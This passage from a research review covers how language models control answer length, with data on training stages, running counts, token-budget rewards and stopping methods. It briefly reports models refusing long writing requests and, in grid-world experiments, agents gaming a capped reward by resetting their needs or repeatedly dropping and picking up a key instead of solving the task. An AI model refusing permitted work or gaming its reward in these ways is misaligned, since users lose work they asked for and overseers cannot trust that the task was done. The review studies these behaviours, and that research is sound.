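| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1,077 | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 913 | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | 567 | 2.9% | 18.1% |

All four base models wrote less than 14% of the requested length and did worse than their tuned versions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the problem begins in pretraining, perhaps because the data contains too few long texts, and that later training may make refusals more common without being their root cause. Three of the base models also averaged close to the roughly 1,000 words GPT-4o wrote for the same requested length, which would make sense if later training had left a limit from pretraining in place.

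The conclusion is reasonable for early stopping but less secure for refusals. Web text from recent years contains many chatbot conversations, so a base model may have learned to refuse by reading the output of tuned models. The worked examples also matter, because a base model tends to continue a pattern and would write a short answer after short examples. This is evidence about undershoot, and a test at 8,192 words can't show whether the same base models would write too much when asked for 100 words.

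There is little evidence at shorter lengths. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to write ten essays each, of about 1,000 words apiece. The base model wrote 8,186 words in total, 18% too few, and the tuned model wrote 9,241, 8% too few. Neither overshot on average, but ten essays are a small sample, and some essays could have run long even though the totals fell short.

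The study, which was mainly about punctuation and formatting, shows that later training can remove habits as well as add them. The base model's essays contained 28 formatting features, such as headings and lists, while the tuned model's essays contained only five. So even if a base model preferred to write more, we couldn't assume that the tuned model would too.

The clearest case of overshoot in base models is the padded lists that Ivgi and colleagues collected. These lists don't necessarily show a preference for more, because a model that never learned to end its answer will run past any requested number.

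### Measurements at each stage

A few developers publish their models at every stage of training. The best known are the Olmo family, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Tülu 3, which the same institute made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1. Both go through instruction tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), and then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. DPO trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

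Chang and colleagues came closest to testing, at each stage of training, whether models can hit an exact target. They gave Olmo models 7,000 goals, such as making glazed nuts in a slow cooker, and asked for exactly as many steps as a reference answer had, from 5 to 15. The table shows how often the number of steps was wrong and the average answer length in tokens. The reference answers averaged 97 tokens.

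| Model | Wrong count, end of main pretraining | Wrong count, final base model | Wrong count, finished model | Tokens, final base model | Tokens, finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 1B | 12.1% | 10.4% | 37.0% | 83 | 67 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 10.2% | 5.7% | 0.1% | 90 | 96 |
| Olmo 2 32B | 3.3% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 95 | 101 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 3.4% | 2.0% | 0.03% | 97 | 102 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 95 | 101 |

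The final base models gave the right number of steps at least 89% of the time, and none wrote more than the reference on average. Pretraining therefore probably doesn't create a strong preference for more, at least for short lists. Longer pretraining reduced the excess. An early version of Olmo 2 1B averaged 248 tokens, and 35% of its answers repeated a step word for word. By the end of main pretraining, its average had fallen to 82 tokens.

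After the later training stages, four of the five models wrote 5% to 7% more than their base versions. Their answers almost always had the right number of steps, so the extra words went into the steps. Olmo 2 1B instead wrote shorter answers than its base version and got the number of steps wrong more often. It probably left steps out, although Chang and colleagues don't report whether the wrong counts were too high or too low.

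The test may hide some overshoot in the base models. Every prompt contained three examples of the right format and level of detail, and the software ended the output at a fixed stopping mark, partly because base models tend to run on. So a base model that would have continued past the end of the list could still get the count right. The test also compares only the base and finished models, so it can't separate the effect of training on example answers from the effect of training on preference data.

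Qiu and colleagues separated these stages, but they measured how much Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 differed from each other rather than how long either model's responses were. Many of the differences in formatting and typical openings became pronounced during instruction tuning. Later stages increased some differences, such as in the use of headings, and reduced others, such as in the density of lists. If length follows the same pattern, example answers would set a model's usual response length and preference data would adjust it. But a comparison between two models can't show whether both models' responses became longer.

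They treated the base models only as a reference point, because those models needed examples in the prompt. They also discarded incomplete and repetitive answers, which removed up to 24% of the base models' output but mostly less than 4% of the tuned models'. That filter makes sense for studying style, but it would remove many of the answers that matter most for studying overshoot.

### An experiment that would settle the question

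Nobody seems to have tested one model family at every training stage on the same tasks with minimums, maximums and exact targets, although the models are available. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists seven Olmo and Tülu models with separate public versions after instruction tuning, after DPO and after the final stage.

A good experiment could use 400 questions that people can answer well at any length from 25 to 1,000 words, along with documents that contain a known number of true items. Each task would appear without a number and with numbers preceded by "at least", "at most" or "exactly". These numbers would range from well below the model's usual length to well above it. The model would have to end its answer without a stopping mark, and the researchers would keep the answers that ran too long.

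The examples in the prompt need the most care. A base model needs them, so every later version should get the same ones. They should vary in length, and each should match its stated length. If they all ran 20% over, the base model would learn to overshoot from the prompt itself. Repeating the test with different examples would show how much they influence the result.

If the software displayed an accurate count in half of the runs, the same tasks would also help to distinguish a preference for more from misreading numbers or losing count, as the first section described. A model that prefers more should also exceed a minimum by more than the task requires.

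If individual misses had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the standard error would be 1.5 points for the average over 400 tasks and about 2.1 points for the difference between two stages. A six-point change from one stage to the next would therefore be easy to distinguish from noise.

Finding the stage at which overshoot appears would still not identify the cause, because each stage changes many things at once. The researchers could take one base model and instruction-tune two copies, one on long example answers and the other on shorter versions with the same content. They could then train each copy both on ordinary preference pairs and on pairs in which longer and shorter answers win equally often, which would produce four finished models. Here are invented results for a request for exactly 100 words:

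| Main cause | Long examples, ordinary pairs | Long examples, balanced pairs | Short examples, ordinary pairs | Short examples, balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Long example answers | 130 | 130 | 100 | 100 |
| Preference data | 130 | 100 | 130 | 100 |

If all four models overshoot, the cause could be pretraining or something else they share, such as the final stage of reinforcement learning. The overshoot would point to pretraining only if the base model had it too. Developers often end pretraining with a phase of selected text that may already include questions and answers, so the version from before that phase would be a better base model to test.

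## Methods that make models stop at the stated amount

A remedy that works is evidence about what caused the overshoot. If a model stops in the right place only after training that penalises extra text, its earlier training probably penalised extra text too little. If the model misread the number, clearer wording is often enough, such as a line saying that a shorter list is acceptable or a statement of what an agent may do. Other causes usually take more work to fix.

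### A running count

*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* tested whether an outside counter helps models that lose count. Software pauses the model after each sentence, counts the text so far, inserts the total as a short tag and lets the model continue. The prompt explains what the tag means.

The models wrote summaries of US government reports and biographies, with targets from 100 to 400 words. The table shows how many words they missed the target by, on average.

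| Model | Summaries, no count | Summaries, running count | Biographies, no count | Biographies, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.7 | 32.0 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 21.2 | 55.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 16.2 | 51.7 | 22.0 |

The count removed more than half of the error in five of the six comparisons. It didn't change the models' training or the number they had to reach, so this is good evidence that losing count caused much of the error. The errors are absolute, so they don't show whether the count reduced overshoot and undershoot equally.

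Some error would remain even if the models used the count perfectly, because they normally stop at the end of a sentence. With 20-word sentences, stopping at the nearest sentence end would miss the target by about five words on average. The models missed by 9 to 32 words, so they didn't make full use of the count. They did much better when the target was a number of sentences. Qwen3-8B's average error on summaries fell from 3.8 sentences to 0.6, perhaps because a model can't predict exactly how many words its next sentence will add, but each sentence always raises the sentence count by one.

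A count can also increase the average error. With a count, Qwen3-4B's average error on summaries with a token target rose from 58 to 61 tokens. The share of summaries within ten tokens of the target also rose, from 12% to 21%, so others must have missed by more. Adding a worked example to the prompt cut the average error to 26 tokens, so the model seems to have needed to see how to use the count.

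On general questions, the count sometimes led a model to reach the target with a worse answer. With token targets, Qwen3-8B's quality score from a model judge fell from 7.8 to 6.8, and its average error didn't improve. To fix this, the researchers had the model answer about 10,000 questions, changed the number in each request to roughly match the length of the answer, and trained the model on these pairs with running counts. This cut the average error from 60 tokens to 16 and raised the quality score to 8.0.

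Training on the same answers without running counts also cut the error, to 24 tokens, so the model could improve without an outside counter. This fits the possibility that models roughly track the length of their answers but haven't learned to relate it to the number in the request.

### Training with a token budget

Reasoning models often don't follow a token budget unless they've been trained to. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) prompted Qwen3-8B to keep its reasoning on school maths problems under a token limit. The model used 433 tokens when the limit was 256 and 735 when the limit was 1,024. The second result is within its limit, but quadrupling the limit increased the length by only 70%. In the habitual-length formula used earlier for word limits, these results correspond to a habitual length of about 600 tokens and a weight of about 0.4 on the request. Two results can't test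 a formula with two unknowns, but they are consistent with the model adjusting its length only partly towards the stated number.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to follow such budgets. They added "Think for N tokens" to maths problems, choosing N at random between 100 and 4,000. The first version, L1-Exact, received the reward

C − 0.0003 × |N − L|,

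where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the number of tokens the model wrote. They then trained it further with a reward meant for maximum budgets, which produced L1-Max:

C × clip(α(N − L) + 0.5, 0, 1).

α sets how much each token affects the reward, and "clip" turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. The table shows the reward for a correct answer under both formulas when α is 0.0003 and the budget is at least 2,000 tokens.

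| Length of a correct answer | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens under budget | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 under | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| On budget | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 over | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2,000 over | 0.4 | 0 |

The first reward is a softened point target. The second is close to a ceiling, but it keeps rising as a correct answer gets shorter, so it trains the model to use fewer tokens as well as to stay within the budget.

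On maths problems, L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the budget. The root-mean-square error, in which overshoot and undershoot don't cancel, was 18%. For a budget of 1,000 tokens, the average would be off by about 30 tokens, while a typical answer would miss by closer to 180. Another 500 training steps reduced the root-mean-square error to 10% but slightly lowered accuracy at large budgets.

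L1-Exact had no outside counter, so these results show that a model can learn to track the length of its own output fairly well. The skill carried over only partly to other subjects. The average length was off by 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge, with most of the error at large budgets. Long reasoning is rarely useful for a question of fact, so many of these misses were probably undershoots.

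The measured loss in accuracy depends on which model is used for comparison. Aggarwal and Welleck found that L1-Exact scored about one percentage point below a version of the same model trained with answers limited to about 4,000 tokens but without a stated budget. L1-Max matched that version. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead compared both with the original model, which could write much longer answers. The table gives that paper's results on four maths tests, including those for its own method.

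| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens | Lowest and highest test averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.1% | 5,176 | 3,019–8,140 |
| L1-Exact | 44.6% | 3,904 | 3,734–4,138 |
| L1-Max | 45.4% | 2,231 | 1,701–2,979 |
| LACONIC | 50.3% | 2,462 | 1,556–3,976 |

The last column shows the effect of the two L1 rewards. L1-Exact wrote about the same amount on every test, easy or hard. L1-Max wrote more on the hardest test and was slightly more accurate overall with 43% fewer tokens. A maximum is a better instruction for reasoning than an exact length, because nobody needs exactly 3,000 tokens of reasoning.

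LACONIC comes closer to a true ceiling. If B is the budget, its cost is

max(0, (L − B) / B),

so every answer within the budget costs nothing. Liu and colleagues first tried the cost without the "max", which becomes negative below the budget and so keeps rewarding shorter answers. It pushed the model towards extremely short ones. With the "max", an answer of 1,000 tokens and one of 1,900 cost the same under a budget of 2,000, while one of 3,000 has a cost of 0.5.

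Training multiplies this penalty by a weight and subtracts it from the reward. The weight rises when the average answer is over budget and falls, eventually to zero, when the average is under it. An upper limit on the weight keeps a long correct answer from scoring below a short wrong one. The trained model was nearly as accurate as the original and used about half the tokens. But the budget is fixed during training, so a user can't change it in the prompt, and answers in the tests averaged 2,462 tokens, above the budget of 2,000.

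Other projects have built on these ideas. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a company's reasoning model trained with L1's exact reward for about 300 steps and then its maximum reward for about 100, using budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. *BudgetThinker* (2025) combines budget training with markers that show how many tokens are left. In its tests on maths problems, the model kept to its budget better and used more of it than a model trained with an earlier method, which often stopped too soon.

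*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) gives the model several problems at once with one shared token budget, for example 5,120 tokens for three problems, and has no penalty on length. If the model uses too many tokens checking the first answer, it may run out before it finishes the third and lose the reward for that problem. Extra checking therefore has a downside, which it did not have for Bostrom's paperclip maker. The model also reasoned more briefly when it later received one problem at a time.

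### Limits that the prompt never mentions

A model can learn to stop at a length limit that it has never been shown. During reinforcement learning, developers usually cut off answers at a maximum length to save money, and an unfinished answer gets no reward. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on maths problems with a cap of about 4,000 tokens and then allowed it 64,000. It wrote about 5,000 tokens on average, compared with 27,300 before the training. Its accuracy was 35 percentage points higher than the original model's at a limit of 4,000 tokens but 30 points lower at 64,000.

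They then changed one part of the training at a time to find the cause. The table shows accuracy on competition maths. The reinforcement learning runs had a cap of about 8,000 tokens, and the last two rows use example answers of at most about 4,000 tokens.

| Training | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens | Accuracy at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Standard GRPO | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| GRPO without division by answer length | 48.4% | 55.6% |
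| GRPO on easier problems | 20.7% | 72.0% |
| GRPO with a forced answer at the cap | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Examples that ended naturally | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| Examples cut short and then answered | 18.5% | 40.4% |

The original model did badly with an 8,000-token limit largely because it ran out of space on 95% of its attempts. Training taught it to finish in time, but the trained model gained little from extra space. Dividing by answer length, which can make wrong answers grow longer during training, made almost no difference here.

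The way the training treated unfinished answers mattered most. On easier problems, where fewer answers reach the cap, the model kept more of its ability to use extra space. When the software made the model give an answer at the cap instead of scoring the attempt as zero, the model hardly changed. The two sets of examples had the same maximum length, yet only the ones the researchers had cut short taught the model to stop early. Short answers alone therefore don't teach the model to stop early. It has to train on reasoning that stops before its natural end, or score zero when it doesn't stop in time.

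Zavidnyi and colleagues made the trained model continue by removing its final answer and adding "Wait", up to four times. The model used more tokens, but its accuracy on competition maths with a 64,000-token limit didn't improve. The training had evidently changed how the model reasoned as well as when it stopped.

On a programming test, the version trained with the 8,000-token cap wrote 8,300 tokens on average instead of 38,300, and its accuracy was only one point lower than the original model's at the 64,000-token limit. A penalty for running over can therefore remove a lot of unneeded text, but a single fixed cap makes the model write too little on problems that need more.

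### Thresholds with no upper limit

Satisficing sounds like a natural way to build a model that stops at enough. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea in a method called SITAlign, which steers a model while it writes and needs no further training of that model. It maximises one objective, such as helpfulness, while keeping the others above set thresholds:

maximise the expected value of Q₁ − β₁ × (distance from the original model),
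subject to the expected value of Qᵢ being at least βᵢ for every other objective i.

Each Q estimates how well the finished answer will score on one objective, given the text so far and a possible next token. In one example, a harmlessness score runs from −36 to 0. A model judge rated more than 90% of answers that scored at least −12 as harmless, so −12 is a reasonable threshold.

To choose the next token, SITAlign uses

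new probability ∝ old probability × e^((Q₁ + λ₂Q₂ + … ) / β₁),

where each λ is the weight on one of the other objectives. If the expected harmlessness score is comfortably above −12, its ideal weight is zero and harmlessness no longer affects the choice. An answer that scores −2 gets no more credit than one that scores −11, but no less either.

Each threshold is thus a minimum, like the acceptable price in Simon's house example, and the main objective has no upper limit. If the helpfulness score favours long answers, SITAlign will favour them too, and only the penalty for moving away from the original model limits this. The method beat an earlier one by 22.3% on a measure of helpfulness while meeting the harmlessness threshold, but that result isn't evidence about whether a model will stop at a stated amount.

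SITAlign could impose a ceiling if one of its objectives were negative length. If L is the length in words, requiring −L to be at least −100 is the same as requiring L to be at most 100. But the threshold applies to an expected value, so a model equally likely to write 50 or 150 words would satisfy it.

### Rewards with a cap

Another approach is to limit the total reward an agent can get from satisfying a need. Once the agent has met the need, it should gain nothing by continuing and can turn to its task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this on small agents trained from scratch in simple grid worlds, rather than on language models. In the main task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps.

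Besides the reward for reaching the goal, each agent had three needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking up the key and opening the door. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. The agent's total drive D was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it began at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent earned the amount by which D fell. Over a whole episode, the intermediate values cancel:

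(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D₍T−1₎ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

Since D can't be negative, no behaviour could earn more than 0.75 from relieving needs.

Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that set all three needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 training runs with this action produced an agent that reliably solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, the results were 0 of 20 with the action and 20 of 20 without it. The agents with the extra action kept their needs low and rarely reached the goal.

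The agents weren't maximising their reward, though. On 200 sample layouts, they earned about 0.7 in total, while the best solutions Metoyer calculated earned at least 1.46 on every layout by using the reset action once or twice and then going to the goal. The cap had removed the incentive to abandon the task, but the training method still failed to teach the agents the task.

The agents' choices also remained close to random. They used the reset on 6% to 27% of their steps, depending on the setting, compared with 14% for an agent choosing entirely at random. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that random behaviour already collects most of the capped reward when a reset is available, and that this makes the rare reward for reaching the goal harder to learn from.

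Penalizing the reset solved the problem. In one setting, 1 of 20 runs succeeded with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. When the agent had no needs and was rewarded only for the goal, 11 of 20 runs succeeded, so adding needs that it could relieve without penalty lowered the success rate.

Some agents overdid an action even without the reset. When the needs grew quickly, many of them repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again. This kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum, and it earned far less than solving the task. The behavior resembles the *BioBlue* runs in which GPT-4o mini managed one level and let the other grow unchecked. But the agents' behavior depended on a detail of the training method and didn't persist in the second task, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a shared cause.

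A language model starts with much more knowledge than these agents, and Metoyer describes any link to language-model training as speculation. The experiments show, however, that capping the reward doesn't by itself produce the intended stopping. An agent also has to discover the better behaviour during training, and penalizing the unwanted action can make that easier.

### Stopping from outside

Software can end an answer even when the model would have continued. In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) raised the probability of the end-of-text token as an answer grew, so that most long answers ended soon after about 380 tokens. Their full method, MinimalLM, allows this only where a sentence has ended and all brackets and code blocks are closed. It also asks the model for a complete answer of about 200 words. They tested three open-weight models on 330 questions.

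| Method | Tokens saved | Answers cut off | Quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 5.7% | 8.42 |
| Instruction only | 45.3% | 0.6% | 8.07 |
| Raised stopping probability only | 32.6% | 59.3% | 7.51 |
| Both, stopping anywhere | 50.8% | 17.3% | 7.83 |
| Raised stopping probability at safe points, no instruction | 19.8% | 0.3% | 8.22 |
| MinimalLM | 47.6% | 0.0% | 8.04 |

Raising only the stopping probability ruined many answers. When a question asked for five examples of how politicians use a statistical fallacy, Mistral-7B stopped in the middle of the third. The higher probability changed where the answer ended but not what the model was going to write. With MinimalLM, the same model gave all five examples in 421 tokens, compared with 618 without intervention.

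The instruction alone produced nearly all of the saving, cutting tokens by anywhere from 17.5% for Mistral-7B to 68.4% for Qwen2.5-3B. These models could evidently write much shorter answers, but didn't until the prompt stated a length. The rest of MinimalLM mainly helped Mistral-7B, raising its saving to 23.1%.

An answer can end with a complete sentence and still leave something out. A model judge flagged missing content in 22.9% of answers produced with MinimalLM and 12.6% of those produced without it. However, its ratings of missing content agreed poorly with people's, and a manual check of 24 MinimalLM answers found none incomplete. Asking for 200 words can lengthen an answer that was already short. In a separate test with one question per subject, Mistral-7B's answer to the maths question grew from 183 tokens to 260.

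Steering an answer from the start works better than cutting it off. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, trained a separate model to predict, at every token, how much of the answer remains. Its prediction target is

−(1 − γⁿ),

where n is the number of tokens left and γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, the value is about −0.99 with 500 tokens left, −0.63 with 100 and −0.10 with ten. Software uses the predictions to favour next tokens that lead to an answer of the right length, so the model can begin to wrap up well before the end.

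On school maths problems with answers of about 200 tokens, this method got 63% right, while cutting answers off got 6%. On a version of *LIFEBench* with targets in tokens, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for exact lengths from 30.9 to 64.8 out of 100. An existing method that revises the answer over eight rounds did better, at 71.3. Combining the two raised the score to 83.6 and cut the average miss from 14% of the target to 6%, but it needed extra computation for both the predictions and the repeated attempts.
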